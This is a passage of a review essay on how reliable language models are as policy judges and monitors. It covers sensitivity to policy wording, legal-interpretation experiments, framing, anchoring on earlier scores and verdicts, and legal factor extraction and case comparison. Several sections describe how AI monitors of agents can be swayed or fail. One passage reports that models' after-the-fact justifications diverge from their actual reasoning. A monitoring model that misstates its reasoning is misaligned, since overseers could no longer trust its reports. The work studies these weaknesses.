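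### From six criteria to hundreds of clauses

Real policies can contain hundreds of clauses, with definitions, cross-references and exceptions to exceptions. Weng and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results extend to policies of that size. Each case in a long policy may depend on only a few clauses, so rewording the rest might not change the verdict. But a long policy has more exceptions to move and can put them much further from the rules they qualify, and the results for moved exceptions suggest that this distance could matter.

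Even two short policies gave different results. Under a second policy, which the researchers based on ASSEBench's list of risky behaviours, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points, moving it from the least sensitive small judge to the most sensitive. Haiku's rate fell from 3.6 to 0.5 points. A company therefore has to test the policy it uses.

The test doesn't need many cases to detect a large effect. Weng and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with 5% repeat disagreement, about 185 cases give a good chance of detecting a rewording effect that adds 5 points of disagreement, and 477 cases are needed for one that adds 3 points. Having people check that the reworded policies are equivalent is harder, because the work grows with the length of the policy.

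### Earlier experiments with legal questions

Legal scholars ran into this problem when judges began asking chatbots what words meant. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", a term in an insurance contract. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, put the same question to Ministral 8B, a small open model. Its answer was that the installation could be landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the answer became that it typically was not.

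The added question arguably hints at a negative answer. Waldon and colleagues also sampled each reply only once, so noise could explain the reversal. ChatGPT's answers did vary between samples. When Lee and Egbert asked it Newsom's question 100 times, in an experiment that Waldon and colleagues describe, it gave a plain yes 68 times and a qualified answer 32 times.

Later experiments were much larger. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompting from the bench* that Jonathan Choi tested five legal scenarios with 2,000 paraphrases of each and found considerable sensitivity to wording. They also asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes in nine different ways, and found that slight changes in format could reverse a model's conclusion.

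Some of their variants test whether a model can handle negation, since the correct answer to "is John not covered?" is the opposite of the answer to "is John covered?". A mistake on these variants doesn't necessarily mean that the model read the contract differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because one question reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated the disagreement.

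In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". The experiments by Waldon, Purushothama and their colleagues give courts reason for caution, but those experiments tested older or smaller models, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model judge would change its verdict when the wording changes.

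### Making verdicts depend less on wording

Weng and colleagues suggest judging each case under several equivalent versions of the policy, but they leave testing this to future work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that voting across repeated runs of one judge mainly reduces sampling noise. If the policy's wording biases the judge towards one verdict, it does so in every run, so in principle varying the wording should help where repeating the same version can't.

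Suppose a judge returns "violation" 90% of the time under two versions of a policy but 20% of the time under a third. A company that uses the third version and takes the majority of 11 runs will get "violation" only about 1% of the time. If it instead runs each version once and takes the majority, it will get "violation" about 85% of the time. That is an improvement only if "violation" is the right verdict. As with repeated runs, it may be safer to send the case to a person whenever the versions disagree.

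A panel of different models could also help, because the judges in Weng and colleagues' study mostly flipped on different cases. They prove that if three judges each flip independently on 5% of clear cases, their majority verdict flips on at most 0.75%. But the proof doesn't account for panels that start with a 2–1 split, where a single flip can change the result. Each pair of judges among GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and DeepSeek agreed on 85% to 88% of cases, so the three split on about one case in five. If clear cases split as often, the panel would flip on about 2.5% of them, half the rate of a single judge.

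Simpler questions may be less sensitive to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced their five-point coherence ratings to "high" and "low", the loss from rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The judges had still rated on the five-point scale, though, and might behave differently if asked to choose between two verdicts.

Splitting up a long policy could also help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that judges were less reliable when they had to check several requirements in one call, and recommends checking them one at a time or in small batches when the budget allows. A company that does this must keep each rule together with its exceptions and definitions. Otherwise, a judge given only a rule against sharing data may flag a disclosure that an exception permits.

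The simplest precaution is to settle on one wording and test every edit before using it. The company can run a fixed set of past cases several times under both the old and new versions, then have a person read the cases where the verdicts changed. It should also record the policy version used for each verdict. Otherwise, an auditor looking for contradictory decisions could blame the judge for treating two cases differently when the company had changed the policy between them.

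## Do irrelevant facts and framing sway the verdict?

A judge applying the same policy may still respond to things the policy makes irrelevant, such as how likeable a user is, how vividly a report describes the damage, or whether the judge has just rejected ten other cases. In an experiment where human judges often departed from the law, the best recent models completely ignored how likeable a party was. But earlier verdicts and scores in the judge's input still affect strong models.

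### Eight versions of a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had written for 61 US federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, while Kansas law, as the materials describe it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

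The eight versions combine three differences:

- The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.
- The accident happens in Kansas and both parties live in Nebraska, or the reverse.
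- Either Parker or Rodgers is the more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic rather than dealing drugs.

The correct answer depends on where the court is and where the accident happened, but not on which party is sympathetic. The experiment therefore tests both whether verdicts change in the right direction when relevant facts change (directional sensitivity) and whether they stay the same when an irrelevant fact changes (invariance).

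GPT-5 received the same briefs and legal sources as the judges and decided each version 25 times. It followed the law in all 200 runs, while 52% of the judges did so. The table combines the versions that differ only in who is sympathetic.

| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
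| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Sympathy had little effect on the judges either. They chose Kansas law, which favours the defendant, in 10 of 30 cases with a sympathetic defendant and 9 of 31 with a sympathetic plaintiff.

GPT-5 probably didn't remember the answers. It could not identify the study from its materials, and it got the same perfect score when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment. It made no errors in 200 runs, so its error rate on these eight texts is probably below 1.5%. But the texts are all versions of one dispute, so the result is much weaker evidence about other cases. The human judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may do better in court.

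Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in 50%, slightly below the judges' rate. None of the models showed a sympathy effect.

### A rule and a standard that differ in two ways

Wyoming's doctrine is a rule that specifies the deciding fact in advance, while South Dakota's is a standard that requires the court to weigh several facts. The judges followed the rule in 10 of 13 cases (77%) and the standard in 22 of 48 (46%). The difference was not statistically significant, and even a significant difference in this experiment would not have settled whether rules constrain judges more than standards do.

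The two doctrines also favour different states. A judge who believes the place of the accident should always matter most would follow Wyoming's doctrine and violate South Dakota's, even if both were rules. The experiment can't separate this preference from the effect of a doctrine being a rule or a standard.

GPT-4.1 had the opposite preference. It followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none, so it must have chosen the law of the parties' home state all 200 times. Its 50% score is what random guessing would average, but its verdicts were perfectly predictable and did not depend on which court was hearing the case.

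Separating the two explanations would require adding a rule that points to the parties' home and a standard that points to the accident. A company testing whether its judge handles strict rules better than flexible ones should likewise write both versions to favour the same verdict.

### Is departing from the rule an error?

Klerman and Spamann counted every departure from the expected law as an error. Posner and Saran use the same definition but doubt it is right for South Dakota. South Dakota's standard requires courts to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and called the argument from the parties' shared home "trivial". Posner and Saran think the standard may allow this. If so, some of the gap between GPT-5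 and the judges reflects a different reading of the law. Under Wyoming's clearer rule the gap is 23 points instead of 54, though 13 judges are too few for a reliable estimate.

Other departures were plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. They relied on Rodgers's move after the accident, but the legal test is where the parties lived when the accident happened.

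Some judges may also have wanted to avoid the cap because it would deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The law called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Both judges who avoided it in Wyoming cited a public policy exception. In South Dakota, none of the 17 judges who avoided the cap when the law called for it mentioned that exception. GPT-4o also tended to avoid the cap, and it cited Nebraska's lack of one in 7 of its 21 wrong decisions. Klerman and Spamann's sample is too small to show that the judges were averse to caps.

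Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether such departures are faults. Formalists hold that judges should apply the law as it stands. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality and policy, and many think this prevents absurd or unjust results. On the realist view, GPT-5's perfect score could be a weakness, and Posner and Saran warn that a rigidly formalist AI judge might endanger the rule of law.

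The realist argument is weaker for a policy judge. Courts help to develop the law, but nobody has authorized a company's monitoring model to rewrite the company's policy, and the company can amend a bad rule within hours. Strict application still has drawbacks, as when the judges in Ahmed and colleagues' audit marked life-saving CPR instructions as violations. A sensible compromise is for the judge to apply the policy as written and send a case to a person when the result looks harmful.

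Judges who depart from a rule without saying so would also make a record of precedents unreliable. If a judge avoids the cap because it seems unfair but gives the parties' different home states as the reason, later judges will follow a reason that did not decide the case.

### The earlier war crimes experiment

Posner and Saran had found a similar pattern with an older model. Their *Judge AI* (2026), first posted in January 2025, repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 federal judges. The case was an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically towards the crimes. One precedent did not require this, which supported the conviction, and another did, which supported reversing it. Depending on the version of the case, the defendant either regretted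 the violence and worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the tribunal.

The human judges were more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction, and they gave the precedent little weight. Over 100 runs, the precedent clearly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant had no significant effect. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of those runs, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

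GPT-4o did not follow precedent strictly. It upheld 49 of 50 convictions when the precedent supported them and about three-quarters when the precedent called for reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

The model's individual decisions were also unstable. Each run used a seed, a number that is supposed to fix a model's random choices. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same seeds, only 76 of the 100 decisions were the same, although the average effects of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly.

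Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account did not make it more likely to favor the sympathetic defendant, but it did remove the effect of precedent, which is relevant to the verdict. When GPT-4o instead played a legal scholar reviewing the conviction, Posner and Saran report that it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic. They say this brought it closer to the human judges, but the judges were less likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction.

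GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of 91 law students who had decided the same case, and Posner and Saran infer from this that it judged less well than the professionals. That follows only if the professionals' departures came from good judgement. This may not hold, because many of the judges' departures in the accident case came from misreading where the parties lived.

Some newer models were less consistent than GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect at both temperatures tested, GPT-4.1 showed one at only one temperature, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a reversed effect at one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents, but those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full. Gemini 3 Pro, which received every document in full, showed no sympathy effect at either temperature.

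### Telling the same facts differently

The way a report describes the facts can also change the verdict. *Framing Matters* (2026) kept the facts of each case fixed and varied the values implied by the narration, the period it covered and how vivid it was. On average, 28.6% of models' decisions flipped. Simple instructions meant to prevent this made it worse.

Other framing experiments measure choices rather than verdicts. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, and the share choosing the same option was 4.3% in one version and 68.8% in the other. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose a safe option more often when the scenario described lives saved rather than lives lost. Letting them read extra information narrowed the difference to within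 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 tests.

Those six models answered without reasoning first. The paper cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to the contrast between gains and losses. This matches the accident case, where the two perfect scores came from reasoning models. But o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, which Posner and Saran also class as reasoning models, got more than a fifth of their decisions wrong.

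Giving the judge a persona can make irrelevant facts matter more. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 leading models played jurors with different backgrounds and made 432,000 decisions. The jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was the opposite of their own. The accident experiment gave GPT-5 only a job title, and a company has little reason to give its policy judge more.

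Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that adding text around an unchanged reply flips the verdicts of some safety judges but not others.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Companies can save money by judging many cases in one conversation, where the judge sees its earlier verdicts as it decides each new case. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects verdicts, using 12 models and 63 items. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Each test ran ten times at temperature 1.

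The most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons with the fresh conversation. The rate was about 29% for code, 11% for forum comments and 6% for meals. Temkit did not subtract disagreement between repeated answers to the same item, but it was probably low, since about 97% of answers in fresh conversations matched the majority answer.

Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. The standardised effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's fresh answers varied most as on items where they were unanimous. Earlier verdicts therefore influence close calls the most, and those are the cases where a company most needs an independent verdict.

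The earlier verdicts mattered more than the length of the conversation. In a test on code with two small models, Temkit replaced 50 judged items with trivia such as the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano's average shift fell from 30 percentage points to 5, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 45 to 18.

Temkit gives good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but not that they make judges stricter. The paper concludes that conversation history pushes judges towards "no", and that a run of "no" answers has a stronger effect than a run of "yes" answers. But it defines its score for a mostly-"no" history as the increase in "no" answers, and that score was −11 points, which would mean fewer "no" answers. When Temkit measured the same two small models' answer probabilities directly, "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history.

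Stronger models were still affected, but less so. The standardised effect was 0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half that of GPT-4.1 Nano. Temkit limited replies to 100 tokens, so models that reason at length before answering might be less affected.

The simplest remedy is to judge each case in a fresh conversation. When that costs too much, Temkit recommends mixing cases likely to pass with cases likely to fail. The evidence for mixing is weak. Temkit reports that "no" answers became steadily more common in a sorted batch, but the batch ran from items that deserved "yes" to items that deserved "no", so a good judge would have produced the same pattern.

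### Earlier scores for the same case

Sometimes the judge sees an earlier verdict on the case it is deciding, for example when an agent revises a rejected reply and submits it again. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the judges also saw a note that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

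Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores barely changed.

In a closer test, GPT-4.1 scored one text with and without a note giving a previous score. Its score usually began with a 5 without the note, but almost always began with a 4 when the note was included. The size of the previous score made little difference, whether it was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the experiment can't show that the previous score alone caused the drop.

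Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it wasn't shown the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it was. On the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a false one. It switched to the false label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

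GPT-4.1 wasn't told these labels were false. If earlier verdicts are usually right, giving them some weight could make a judge more accurate. But companies usually add a second review to catch the first one's mistakes, and a judge that copies those mistakes does this poorly.

A warning to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. On the marketing messages, it eliminated the average loss of accuracy, and only 4.3% of correct verdicts switched to the false label. On a text with a numerical score, the same kind of warning did not reduce the drop, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 points to 0.63.

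*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar problem in newer judges, including GPT-5.5. The judges checked whether documents were up to date, and they missed problems that an incomplete record in their input omitted. When warned that the record was incomplete, they caught most of these problems again, but they also raised the false alarms that the record had prevented. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing the two for each item.

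### What strong models resist

The strongest current evidence that models can resist irrelevant facts comes from cases with sympathetic parties. Sympathy for a party did not sway GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro in the accident case, or Gemini 3 Pro in the war crimes appeal. Reasoning models also seem to resist framing in terms of gains or losses. But earlier verdicts still affected GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier score made Claude 4.5 Sonnet much stricter, and an incomplete record misled GPT-5.5.

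These results come from different kinds of task. The accident case had a definite answer under the expected reading of the law, and the models could study full legal briefs. Temkit's models gave short answers, and the effect was largest on items where they were uncertain. A model that ignores sympathetic details when the law is clear might still be swayed by them in a close case. A company can test this by adding such details to close cases.

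Companies can prevent most carry-over between cases without a better model, by starting a new conversation for each case and leaving out earlier scores. A monitor still needs the agent's earlier steps and the user's messages, because the user may have given permission for a deletion an hour before. The monitor rarely needs its own earlier verdicts. A company that supplies past decisions on other cases as precedents, however, wants them to influence the judge.

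Removing irrelevant facts from the case itself is harder, because a fact's relevance depends on the rule. For example, a user's distress can be irrelevant under a rule about deleting files but decisive under a rule about people in crisis.

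## Can language models find factors and distinguish cases?

Past decisions can guide a policy judge only if something first turns each case into factors. In the file-deletion example, the factors were given. A real judge has to work out from commands and messages that a deletion was irreversible and that nobody had requested it. Then it has to compare the new case with the old ones. A judge may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so it helps that researchers have mostly tested them separately.

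### Labelling factors in court opinions

Much of the work on finding factors concerns drug stops in the United States. Police need reasonable suspicion to detain a motorist for drug trafficking, and courts look for recurring facts, or factors, such as unusual nervousness or an implausible account of the journey. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors*, labelled these factors by hand and trained a language model to find them in new opinions. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 labelled the sentences first, and people confirmed or rejected each label. GPT-4's labels were a useful starting point, but a person still had to check them.

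Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, compared models' factor labels with an expert's by using each set to predict case outcomes. Two simple classifiers predicted whether the court had found reasonable suspicion, using only the factors labeled in each opinion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the expert's labels scored 0.56 with one classifier and 0.66 with the other. Llama 3 70B's labels scored 0.52 and 0.61, and GPT-4o's scored 0.32 and 0.41.

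Llama's labels therefore look nearly as good as the expert's, but the test was small. The classifiers were scored on about 35 opinions, and the court probably found no suspicion in only about ten of them. Predicting outcomes is also an indirect test of the labels, since a wrong label doesn't lower the score if the prediction stays the same.

The task was also easier than a policy judge's because the method first cuts each opinion down to the court's own analysis and conclusion, where a human judge has already picked out the facts that mattered. An agent's trajectory has no such passage, so a policy judge may have to notice that one command among hundreds deleted the only backup.

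### When a model writes the list

A company without a list of factors might ask a model to write one. Gray and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, which read 50 opinions in batches of ten. The prompt defined a factor and gave one example from trade secret law. Either a model or a person new to the subject then merged and tidied the rough lists.

The person's list worked fairly well, scoring 0.56 and 0.46 when Llama 3 70B did the labelling. The lists that models had tidied did worst overall. Some of their factors were too broad, such as "Unusual Behavior", and others were oddly narrow, such as unusual behaviour in a high-crime neighbourhood.

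Every list, including the person's, wrongly counted the officer's training and experience as a factor. Court opinions mention it constantly, and it may make the officer's testimony more believable, but a court can't count it against the motorist. A company that built its list from old moderation notes could make the same mistake with any phrase its reviewers often write.

Llama also proposed a factor the experts had missed, "Use of Disguise or Deception", which Gray and colleagues traced to a case with two boxes wrapped in Christmas paper. They thought it could reasonably count as a new factor, or as part of an existing one about suspicious luggage, if other courts had relied on it too. Models seem useful for suggesting factors, as long as someone who knows the policy decides which ones to keep.

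### Factors inside the model

Zhang and Ashley looked for CATO's 26 trade secret factors in the activations of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Zhang and Ashley trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether a passage contains a given factor.

The probes' score, the chance that a probe ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. Zhang and Ashley also used a tool that breaks activations into thousands of candidate features. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average, five well-chosen features about 0.99, and five random features about 0.55.

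This shows that the activations contain information about the factors, but not that the models use it. Zhang and Ashley trained the probes separately from the models, and the probes' outputs do not affect the models' answers. A probe could probably also detect which industry a passage describes, even if the model ignored the industry when deciding who should win. To test whether a model uses the information, a researcher could suppress the feature that represents security measures and see whether the model's answer changes. Zhang and Ashley suggest such experiments but did not run them.

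Counting words also worked almost perfectly on these passages, so the probes may have detected little more than vocabulary. A harder test would keep the vocabulary and change the facts. "The agent told the user about the deletion" and "the user told the agent about the deletion" contain the same words, but only the first describes a disclosure by the agent. Zhang and Ashley propose similar contrasts, such as describing security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff.

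The models may blur some legal distinctions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of both the factor that competitors could reverse-engineer the information and the factor that the defendant had actually done so. But the full activations still separated each factor's passages from the other passages.

Asking a model which factors it used doesn't establish that it used them, either. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' legal reasoning, cautions against treating the citations a model generates as sufficient evidence that it reasoned faithfully. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues more directly measure which combinations of phrases in the input drive a model's legal judgment.

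### Three tests of comparison

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models compare cases, separately from how well they find factors. The models received cases already reduced to factors, so they could not fail by misreading a text. Each test had 253 invented pairs of trade secret cases, with four factors in the new case and four in the precedent. A program computed the right answers.

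The tests build on one another:

1. List every distinction between the new case and the precedent.
2. Take one distinction and work out whether a lawyer could emphasise it or downplay it.
3. Find all the significant distinctions, which are those that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side cannot downplay.

For the last two, the models also received CATO's hierarchy of factors, concerns and legal issues, with each link marked as strong or weak. A path with any weak link is weak. An opposing factor in the same case blocks a weak path if that factor has a strong path to the same concern. A factor effectively supports every concern it reaches by an unblocked path.

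When a factor is present in only one of two cases, a lawyer can emphasise that distinction if the factor supports a concern that nothing in the other case supports for the same side. The opponent can downplay the distinction if a different factor in the other case supports one of the same concerns. The same distinction can meet both conditions because a factor usually supports several concerns.

### One comparison by hand

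Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a company that sues a former employee. In the precedent, another company lost a similar suit because it had no security measures. The company in the new case had none either, and it had also waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. But this employee knew the information was confidential.

The two cases differ in the waiver and in the employee's knowledge. The defendant won the precedent, so only the employee's knowledge, which favours the company, is a distinction. The waiver favours the defendant and so strengthens the argument for following the precedent.

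That knowledge supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports the issue of a confidential relationship. Nothing in the precedent supported either one for the plaintiff, so the company's lawyer can emphasise the difference. The employee's lawyer could downplay it only if the precedent had a substitute, such as a nondisclosure agreement. It has none, so the distinction is significant and the company has a good argument against following the precedent.

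The test cases were harder. One pair had four distinctions, including that the new defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. The model gpt-oss-120b searched the precedent for a substitute, found none, and classified the distinction as significant. Its whole answer was wrong because it missed that the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports one of the same legal issues by a different route.

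### What the low scores mean

| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

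The perfect scores in the first column are encouraging for precedent-based monitoring because Horty's result model requires only this kind of comparison. The language models failed when they had to decide how much a difference mattered.

The last column understates how well the models did, because an answer counted only if it matched the program's set exactly. A model that found three of four significant distinctions scored the same as one that found none. If Qwen3 judged each distinction correctly 78.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%.

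The scoring rule can't explain GPT-5's result. By the same calculation, GPT-5 should get four distinctions in a row right 72% of the time. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two such cases can have, the figure would be 52%, more than double its actual score. GPT-5 seems to make more mistakes when it has to make many comparisons in one answer, unless the pairs in the last test were harder. Asking about one distinction at a time might avoid much of the drop in accuracy.

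Zhang and colleagues count an answer to the second test as correct if it gives a matching pair of judgements, one about emphasising and one about downplaying, but in the prompt they print, they ask only whether the distinction is significant. If the models answered that yes-or-no question, guessing would give a score of about 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% would be poor. No lawyers took the tests, so it is unclear how well people would do.

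The paper's title refers to the finding that models reasoned for longer when they were wrong. On the second test, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 reasoning tokens on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models overthink, but harder questions would produce the same pattern because they need more thought and cause more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers. Reasoning helped Qwen3, which scored 79% on the second test with it and 30% without.

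All six models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current judge can do. A company can easily rerun the tests on its own judge, because a program generates the cases and answers.

### Arguments without a basis

Judges may also have to explain why a precedent applies. In May 2025, Zhang, Gray and colleagues had eight models write HYPO's three-step argument for *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*. Each model received a new case and two precedents as lists of factors, and argued both sides. GPT-4.1 then extracted the factors attributed to each case in each argument, and a program checked them against the lists.

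On 30 sets of cases with a basis for argument, the models' accuracy at avoiding invented factors ranged from 91% to 99.6%. This measure counts inventions as a share of all the factors in the input, so a model that mentions few factors has few chances to invent one. GPT-4o-mini scored 97% but correctly mentioned only 42% of the factors, so about 7% of the factors it attributed to a case were not in that case. The figure was about 12% for QwQ 32B and below 1% for GPT-4o.

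In the mistake that Zhang and colleagues quote, GPT-4o wrote that the defendants in both the new case and the precedent knew the information was confidential, but this was true only of the new case. A policy judge that mixed up cases in this way could allow an agent's deletion because of a backup that existed only in an earlier case.

Models also left out many factors. Even GPT-4o mentioned only 85%, and most of the others mentioned between 50% and 80%. Some omissions were sensible, because a lawyer has no reason to raise a fact that hurts the client, but others were clearly mistakes. For example, Llama 3 8B's argument for the plaintiff left out a factor that favored the plaintiff and appeared in both the new case and the precedent.

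The models did much worse when there was no argument to make. In another 30 sets, the new case had no factor in common with either precedent, and the prompt told the models to reply with a fixed phrase and stop. GPT-4o did so 87% of the time, QwQ 32B 57% and Llama 4 Maverick 50%. Three models never did. A few failures only used the wrong phrase, but most were full arguments with no basis. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases shared nothing, but then argued from two shared factors that didn't exist.

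This matters for any judge that works from precedents, because sometimes none of them will resemble the new case. The judge should then report that no precedent applies and go back to the policy. The models tested were older, and several were small, but the test is worth repeating on any judge before giving it precedents.

A well-formed argument may also differ from the one that led to the verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compared models' reasoning about moral dilemmas with the justifications they gave afterwards. For every model it could compare, the main type of argument changed between the two on at least 20% of dilemmas. A single model classified the arguments, so some changes may be classification errors. Still, this is another reason to check a judge's justification before recording it with a precedent.

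### Leaving the comparison to a program

Once a case has been reduced to factors, there is little reason to have a language model compare it with other cases. The program that generated the answers for *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* applies the rules the same way every time. A company could have a model label the factors and use ordinary code to determine which precedents bind. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) calls the older hand-built systems "passé" but argues that parts of them can still be combined with language models in hybrids of this kind.

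The labels would then limit how well the system works. If a model labels each factor correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label all eight factors in a pair of cases correctly only 66% of the time. In the other 34% of pairs, the program will compare the cases using at least one wrong label, even if it makes no errors of its own.

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with a formal argumentation method, leaving past cases as plain text. They tested the system on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, five for approval and five against. Given a new application as a list of factors, the language model reads each past case and decides whether those factors cover everything in it. If they don't, the past case is excluded. The model then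 extracts the factors from the remaining cases, and the argumentation method decides the application. The method starts from a default verdict, which a past case with the opposite verdict can defeat, and a more detailed past case can defeat that one in turn.

In their example, the bank rejected one applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and insufficient income, but also a long, stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The method excludes the approval because the new applicant has neither insufficient income nor a long, stable employment history. The rejection still applies, so the method rejects the new applicant, whether its default was to approve or to reject.

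Horty's models would leave that decision open, because the relationship with the bank is a new factor in the applicant's favour. The method ignores which side a factor favours, which can produce worse results. For example, an applicant with a limited credit history, long employment and an adequate income has a stronger application than the one the bank approved, so the a fortiori constraint requires approval. But the method again excludes the approved case, because that case includes insufficient income and the new application does not, and it rejects the applicant. A formal method makes decisions predictable, but a company still has to check that the method treats similar cases the way it wants.

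Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared the hybrid with putting all the cases into one prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o matched the verdict that the formal method reaches from the true factors. Each cell gives accuracy with rejection as the default, then with approval.

| Factors in the new application | One prompt | One prompt that explains the method | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54%, 60% | 64%, 54% | 24%, 46% |
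| 8 | 46%, 62% | 52%, 48% | 74%, 66% |
| 10 | 18%, 80% | 28%, 44% | 98%, 96% |

The hybrid did badly on applications with six factors because the model tended to treat irrelevant past cases as relevant. Only about one past case in 16 was relevant to such an application. With ten factors, that mistake is impossible, because the application contains every factor and so every past case is relevant. But a ten-factor application is contradictory, since the applicant would have both a consistent payment history and a history of missed payments. The comparison also favours the hybrid, because its own decision method defines the right answers and the plain prompt doesn't mention that method.

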